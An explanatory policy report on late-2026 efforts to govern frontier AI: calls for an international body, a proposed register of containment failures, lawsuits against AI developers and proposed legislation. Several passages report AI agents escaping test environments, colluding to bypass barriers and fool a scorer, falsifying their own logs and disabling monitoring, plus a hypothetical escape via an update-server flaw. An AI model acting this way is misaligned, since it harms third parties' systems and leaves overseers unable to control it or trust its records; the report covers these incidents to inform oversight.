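The published results come from earlier and narrower work. That work includes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which it published on 22 September, three weeks before Anthropic announced the new access. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It will need Anthropic's approval to publish that review.

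## Autumn 2026: calls for an international body and an incident register

Embedded evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies invited them, and they can't examine a developer in another country without that developer's consent. In September and October 2026, heads of government and then several hundred scientists asked for an international institution with a wider reach.

### The leaders' call

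Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations in New York on 21 September. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that they were responding to concerns from people inside AI companies, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland has three requests:

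1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
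3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is addressed to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. The third is cautious, since a state could comply with a request to "explore" by holding a meeting.

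The power to convene states would depend on the other two requests. Suppose Rook, Corvid's hypothetical model, crosses a threshold for hacking while only Corvid's staff are using it. The institution could call a meeting about Rook only if Corvid reported the result or an outside evaluator found it.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the call at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, because both its president and prime minister signed. The call remains open to other leaders.

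The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the governments that signed therefore have little power over the companies that build the most capable models. The Commission is the main exception, because it can fine developers that break the AI Act. The others may want an international body because they can't get access to these models alone. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that the risks cross borders, so "effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

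### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, scientists published a narrower open letter about AI models that kept escaping developers' test environments. Around 400 people had signed at launch, according to CNA, and dpa-AFX later counted 463 from 34 countries. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said its drafters had first talked with people in both AI and computer security (Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

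The scientists recommended that organisations developing, deploying or testing "cyber-capable" models immediately adopt strong containment and, at first, air-gap the models by default, isolating them from outside networks. They also called for governments and experts to set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models internet access and to record containment failures. Developers would have to report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

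An air gap can be physical, with no connection to the outside, or it can rely on software that blocks the connection. A model that is good at hacking might get through a software barrier. OpenAI had meant its agents to work without internet access when they attacked Hugging Face in July. A physical gap is much harder to cross, but it makes tests less realistic, because testers would have to build a replica of the internet and a capable model might notice that it is a replica.

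The recommendation is harder to apply to models already in use. The public can now use GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, so OpenAI would have to take it offline if the recommendation were read strictly. The scientists presumably intended the air gap as a temporary measure until the new body had approved something better. But if governments took five years to create that body, the air gap would last that long too, and few companies would wait five years to sell their best models.

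### What a register would record

For Rook's hypothetical escape in March 2027, Corvid's entry in the register might look like this (the format and details are illustrative):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | Corvid; Rook, unreleased |
| Activity | Test of hacking skills |
| Containment | No internet access; one connection to an internal server that supplies software updates |
| Way out | Rook exploited an unknown flaw in the update server |
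| Type of failure | Model defeated a barrier that staff had set up correctly |
| Systems reached | One server at another firm |
| Harm | Repairs costing a few thousand dollars; no injuries |
| Concealment | None found in the logs |
| Timing | Escape on 1 March; discovery on 6 March; report to the firm and the register on 7 March |
| Similar runs | 3 escapes in 20,000 runs |
| Repair | Staff now carry updates in by hand; the server's maker has fixed the flaw |
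| Publication | Summary in April; technical details in September |

The three American state laws might not require Corvid to report this escape, but the scientists' rule would, because containment failed.

Other developers could use the entry immediately to check their own update servers. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of encountering a particular flaw in a given year. Any one of them will probably not encounter it, but there is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one will. All five could then repair it if they shared a register.

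To compare developers, researchers would need to know how many similar runs each had done. If a rival reports 30 escapes in two million runs, it has ten times as many escapes as Corvid but a tenth of the rate. Even the rates could mislead, since a company that looks harder for escapes will find more of them, and a register that recorded only failures could make the most careful company look the worst.

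Publication has risks too. An attacker could copy Rook's method before other firms fix the same flaw, and a future model might learn it from the entry, because developers train models on text from the web. Withholding the technical details for some months would reduce the first risk but not the second, so the body might have to keep some methods confidential permanently.

### Why an AI agency would differ from the nuclear one

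Støre compared the institution proposed in the leaders' call to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also proposed a body like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, along with an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a wider organisation involving many countries. His plan was more ambitious than the leaders' call because governments would have run some of the research as well as setting standards for it.

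The scientists' register has more in common with the way airlines and governments handle accidents and near misses.

| | IAEA | Aviation | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can inspect | Declared nuclear material and sites; more places in states that accept an additional protocol | Wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records | Leaders: unspecified "verification". Scientists: reports of containment failures |
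| What it can compel | Its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council but can't punish it | National investigators can demand evidence, and national regulators can ground aircraft | Nothing so far; scientists want compulsory reports |
| What it publishes | General conclusions; most details stay confidential | Most final accident reports, and near-miss reports without names | Scientists: incidents, eventually |

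AI models are harder to track than nuclear material. The IAEA assumes that about eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal it in a container and monitor it by camera. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy without moving the original, so a seal on Corvid's server would reveal little about how many copies of Rook exist. Inspectors could instead monitor large collections of computer chips, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A limit on chips would therefore need regular revision, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

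The political bargain behind the IAEA would also be a poor fit for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open. A similar bargain for AI would require inspections in countries such as Norway and Kenya but let the United States and China decide what inspectors could see of the leading developers.

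It would probably also take a long time. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but the treaty that required most countries to accept its inspections did not come into force until 1970.

### What aviation does better

Aviation is a more useful model for the register. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. AI developers are in a similar position when one of them finds a way out of a test environment and doesn't tell the others.

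The United States responded with a confidential reporting system, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and others describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots find it easier to trust NASA because it does not regulate airlines.

The scientists want their register to serve "both learning and accountability purposes", but the two can conflict. An engineer at Corvid who expects her report to appear in a lawsuit will probably write less, and may let a lawyer write it. Aviation partly avoids this problem by handling near misses confidentially and publishing a separate investigation after a serious accident. An AI body could do the same, but removing names would protect Corvid much less than it protects a pilot, because there are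 hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a few frontier developers. Readers could often guess which company had the escape.

Another difficulty is getting reliable evidence. Air accident investigators can usually recover a flight recorder that neither the pilots nor the airline could easily alter. Records of an AI agent's actions are stored on the developer's computers, and METR found that some of the agents in the July attack had falsified theirs. A register would be much more reliable if developers had to keep logs that their models could not change.

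Under another aviation rule, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the manufacturer's country takes part. If governments had applied such a rule to AI, Australian investigators could have led the inquiry into the Medicare break-in with American help. Instead, Australia learned of the break-in 83 days after it happened, from an OpenAI email.

But regulators can't withdraw software as easily as they can ground aircraft. In March 2019, authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash. A regulator could order Corvid to shut down its own copies of Rook, but could not recall copies that other people had downloaded.

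### The objections

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI, according to CNA. Some incidents fit this view, such as the one at Irregular, where a setup mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. Others fit it less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, worked together to get around barriers and fool a scorer. But even if LeCun is right about every case, that is a good argument for the register, since engineers in other industries collect reports of failures to avoid repeating them. Researchers could also use the register to help settle the disagreement, by counting how often staff left a barrier open and how often a model broke through a sound one.

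The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters four days before the letter that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with the July attack, which the act might not have required OpenAI to report. The act also can't require developers to warn competitors. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the leaders' call less than three weeks before Virkkunen spoke. Their positions are compatible if the Commission thinks its law is good enough for Europe and wants other countries to have something similar.

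Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, complained instead that governments do not use existing law. He said that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He argued that the European Union and the United States could already enforce European rules and laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible conduct (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

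The history of the IAEA suggests that Spielkamp is right about how long an international body would take to set up. But enforcement would not replace the register, because a prosecutor investigates after a crime comes to light, and the threat of prison gives a company more reason to keep a near miss quiet. Spielkamp also assumes that existing laws cover these cases, which is uncertain when nobody at the company intended the break-in.

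### The American refusal

The most serious obstacle is the position of the United States. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel and a related series of talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She also said that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence (AP (2026)). The panel only reviews existing research, and a government that objects even to that is unlikely to accept inspectors.

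The July attack did not change this. CNews reported that when the Security Council discussed AI in September, the American representative again rejected global governance, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly (translated from the Russian). President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there. Six days after the Security Council meeting, six American companies signed the White House Accord, which relies on auditors the companies choose.

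China says it supports cooperation, but it did not sign the leaders' call either, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader down. The American objection still leaves some room for an agreement, since the representative who spoke in February said that the administration would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI. A standards body outside the UN with a limited membership would meet that objection, though it would also leave out China.

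### What governments did next

The United States and China have preferred to deal with each other directly. Senior officials from both countries pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September, the day before the leaders' call, according to The Straits Times. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

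A channel for incidents is useful even between governments that do not trust each other. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's computers, officials in Washington would have trouble telling whether the agents had escaped from a test or the Chinese state had launched an attack. A quick explanation from Beijing could prevent retaliation. But the channel connects only two governments, so it would not by itself help a developer in France fix the same flaw, or give researchers anything to study.

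Other governments took up parts of the leaders' call. In late September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and include incident reporting, according to Nichols. On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments, companies and researchers for what became the Paris Call. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed that day, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google, Meta or xAI (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)).

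The Paris signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to ensure that their models can be interrupted and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

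The declaration names the leaders' call among the efforts it builds on. Four of the six governments had signed both by then, or five counting Bahrain, whose foreign minister signed the first. The Paris Call goes further in that companies signed it too, but it moves only from exploring an international institution to studying one. The repository would contain test results, so it is not the incident register the scientists called for. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

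The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the Paris meeting, but their governments did not sign that day. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment and said countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global agreement. Three days after Paris, Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing advanced models, in a statement that "does not create rights or obligations" (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

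UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the leaders' call on the day it launched, and the scientific panel released a brief on the loss of human control over AI the same day (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). An institution could build on two existing mechanisms, the panel and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 (dpa-AFX's *UN Announces Two New Mechanisms To Promote Cooperation On AI Governance* (2025)), but neither can inspect a developer or require a report.

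In November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on these two bodies. Its title describes it as supporting their work, and China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The European Union opposed the draft, although European governments had voted for the panel in February. States that want the UN to work on AI may therefore still struggle to agree on the terms. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and the Global Dialogue is to meet again in New York in 2027.

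## November 2026: accusations, lawsuits and requests for new law

Governments may need years to create an international body for AI. In November 2026, critics of AI companies turned to investors and the courts instead, and took much of their evidence from the companies' own warnings and promises.

### The statement against Anthropic

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign its extinction statement. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published a statement against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long and makes four charges:

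- Anthropic warns that AI that improves itself could concentrate power and escape human control, but races to build it first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.
- It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power. Unlike most earlier statements, it doesn't call for tests, evaluators or a law.

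The website lists about 90 signatories, including the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark, who wants a ban on superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" else. They share a distrust of Anthropic but are unlikely to agree on what it should do. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, has worked for a competitor, xAI, which he co-founded.

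Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed many of the earlier statements but were not on the list on the day of publication. None is known to have explained why, and they may not have been asked. The technology editor Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, had already disputed one of the charges, judging that Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it" when they warn about AI. But sincerity is only a partial defence, because people who believe their own warnings can still build a dangerous system.

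### What documents show about the charges

Anthropic's own filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before the share sale supports the charge about self-improving AI. According to Mint, the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of the company's model Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic presented this to investors as a potential competitive advantage. The filing doesn't show that Anthropic would refuse to slow down if its rivals did, though readers may infer that from the word "races".

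The charge about weakened pledges is accurate except for the word "quietly", since Anthropic openly dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety's post *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* warned of a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development leads companies to weaken their commitments further.

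The center accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York, but the evidence is mixed. In California, Anthropic got SB 1047 amended but then cautiously supported it, and it endorsed SB 53 although it preferred a federal law, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports. The New York accusation is harder to check because published accounts of lobbying there mostly describe technology companies in general. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in September 2026 supports the center's accusation more strongly than the evidence from either state.

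Whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" depends on the standard. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement is not a technical test of the company's models. Anthropic received a C+ in the AI Safety Index, the best grade of any company, which is consistent with it being more careful than its rivals but still not careful enough.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and is not known to have answered the statement since. Its closest reply came in September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its Responsible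 Scaling Policy. That claim compares Anthropic with other companies and does not address the charge that it weakened its own promises, including those in the policy it cited.

Tegmark urged people to think carefully before investing. The share sale still raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. Most investors had probably placed their orders before the statement appeared, so the result doesn't show that they rejected the charges.

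### Four advocacy groups ask for a freeze

On 12 November, six days before the statement, four non-profit groups sued in San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX) from building more capable models. The groups were Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, whose head, Phil Aroneanu, also signed the statement against Anthropic.

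The groups sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices even when no competitor is involved. Their argument has four main steps, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, and Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*:

1. California's public policy is to promote the safe development of frontier AI, prevent public nuisances and protect computers from unauthorised access.
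2. The companies violate this policy by developing models that they know they cannot reliably control.
3. They are responsible for what those models do. Under Californian law, a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own.
4. The groups have suffered as a result, because they had to divert resources from other planned work.

The fourth step is needed because private plaintiffs who use this law must show that they lost money or property.

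The second step relies heavily on the companies' own words. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and Musk's warning that AI could destroy civilisation. It also cites a Securities and Exchange Commission filing in which Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* adds Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

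Neither Altman's remark nor Amodei's estimate shows that a particular model is unsafe now. Altman made his remark in the year OpenAI was founded, long before it had a product, and Amodei's estimate concerns the whole future of AI. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence because existing models carried it out when their developer lost control of them.

The groups want an immediate order against developing or deploying any system more capable than a company's best current model. If the court applied this limit company by company, Meta could not build a model as good as one that Anthropic already sells, so the order would preserve the leaders' advantage over the other defendants. The order would not bind developers outside the case. The court would also need a way to compare models, since a new one might be better at programming but worse at biology.

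Aroneanu wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future", according to the plaintiffs' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. These conditions closely resemble those in the 2025 statement on superintelligence, but the groups want a judge to impose them under existing law.

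Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. The companies will probably argue that legislators, not a judge, should decide whether to freeze an industry. As of early December, the court is not known to have ruled on the request.

### California sues OpenAI

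On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a narrower case against OpenAI in the same court. He wants OpenAI to monitor its agents properly and test them in secure environments, but he did not ask for a freeze.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of letting agents enter other people's systems. He also argues that this testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people, and that the danger outweighs its social value.

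CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta cites nearly ten years of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which suggest that the company could have foreseen the July attack. He also cites its assurances that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. The state calls these assurances deceptive because OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

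The complaint also draws on later disclosures. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later, OpenAI published research that found that more capable models were harder to supervise.

Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, so outsiders can't yet tell how many were serious.

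The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe a total of $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by treating misleading statements separately. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

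OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". METR's findings support this, since it documented incidents at all the major companies. But other companies' incidents do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. OpenAI also cites the technical and independent reports it published and says it has strengthened its safeguards.

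California and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has told the state. In its complaint, the state describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief officials and still withhold the underlying documents.

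Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could force OpenAI to give a fuller account of what happened. The state's lawyers could demand internal records that METR's investigators never saw. Much of this would probably stay private if the parties settled before trial. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

Other states have made broader requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. Eight states that sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

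Such cases may discourage companies from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI's warnings and its admission about the 80 incidents helped the state's case, and a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. Companies can't avoid the subject entirely, because state laws require them to publish safety protocols, and securities law requires those that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks. But they could still cut the details they now share voluntarily, which are often what outsiders need most.

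### The essays of 30 November

Two weeks after California sued OpenAI, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published essays on limiting AI development. Amodei asked Congress for four main measures, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily.
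- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to train future ones.

The waiting period is the newest of these proposals. Suppose Corvid, the hypothetical developer, finishes its model Rook on 1 March. With a 90-day wait, Corvid could not use Rook to help train its successor until 30 May, though it could use an older model. If Corvid finished a new model every 120 days, it could use each one to help train the next for only 30 days, or 60 days under the shorter wait. During the wait, evaluators could look for dangers before Rook could pass them on to its successor.

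The rule would slow self-improvement but not prevent it, and its effect would depend largely on when the waiting period starts. If it starts when training ends, the period could run while Corvid prepares Rook for release. If it starts only at release, a model that Corvid keeps for internal use might never become eligible to help.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining of a new model, the long first stage in which it learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But it does not restore the company's promise to pause, because the company itself decides when the delay ends.

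Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their essay hours later. They argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", even if developers manage to make it share human aims. They reasoned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This goal is more ambitious than a waiting period, but such a limit would be hard to enforce. Somebody would have to choose which people and tasks to use for the comparison, then stop training before a model passed the limit.

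### Which bills carry these requests

The closest match in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer of 2026. It would give officials strong powers to write rules and to shut down models in an emergency, according to legal researcher Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill is not known to include Amodei's waiting period.

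Anthropic's own draft, which leaked in September, was weaker in both respects. It would have given officials almost no power to write rules, and the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act's provisions for auditors by giving them a continuing role and better access to information, but it would also have overridden more state law.

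Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a reply that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft translated earlier proposals and left out newer ideas, including some from Amodei's September essay. He also wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and promised to clarify the states' remaining role. thezvi answered that the draft did not set such a standard.

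Three other bills would tighten export controls, another request in Amodei's essay. They would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. None would require a safety test or an incident report. OpenAI also supports the three bills. At the end of November, legislators were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year.

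Democrats won control of Congress in November, which makes safety legislation more likely. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Whether companies ask for rules that suit them

Critics of different political views suspect that AI companies seek rules for their own benefit. In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted to use regulation against its competitors. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the older complaint about distraction from neglected dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

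The usual reply, that the rules would also bind the companies asking for them, is true of most of Amodei's requests, but the burden would be unequal. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has METR's evaluators in its offices, so requiring the same of everyone would mainly affect its rivals. Export controls would mostly hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers. These requests may still be good policy, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices.

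The waiting period and the power to halt development are better evidence. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, so a waiting period that kept the company from using its newest model would hurt it a lot. A government power to halt development would be especially risky for Anthropic, which is in a legal battle with the White House over military use of its models. Bullock suggested that fear of the government abusing such a power could justify the weaker powers in the September draft. Amodei's November request that the government have this power therefore seems to go against his company's interests more than the draft did.

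The draft's limits on state law fit the critics' charge best, because they would have freed Anthropic from some state rules in exchange for a federal law with little enforcement. Anthropic's lobbying on the next bill will test its position better than the essay does. If legislators offer to pass a bill without the waiting period, the company will have to decide whether to keep asking for it.
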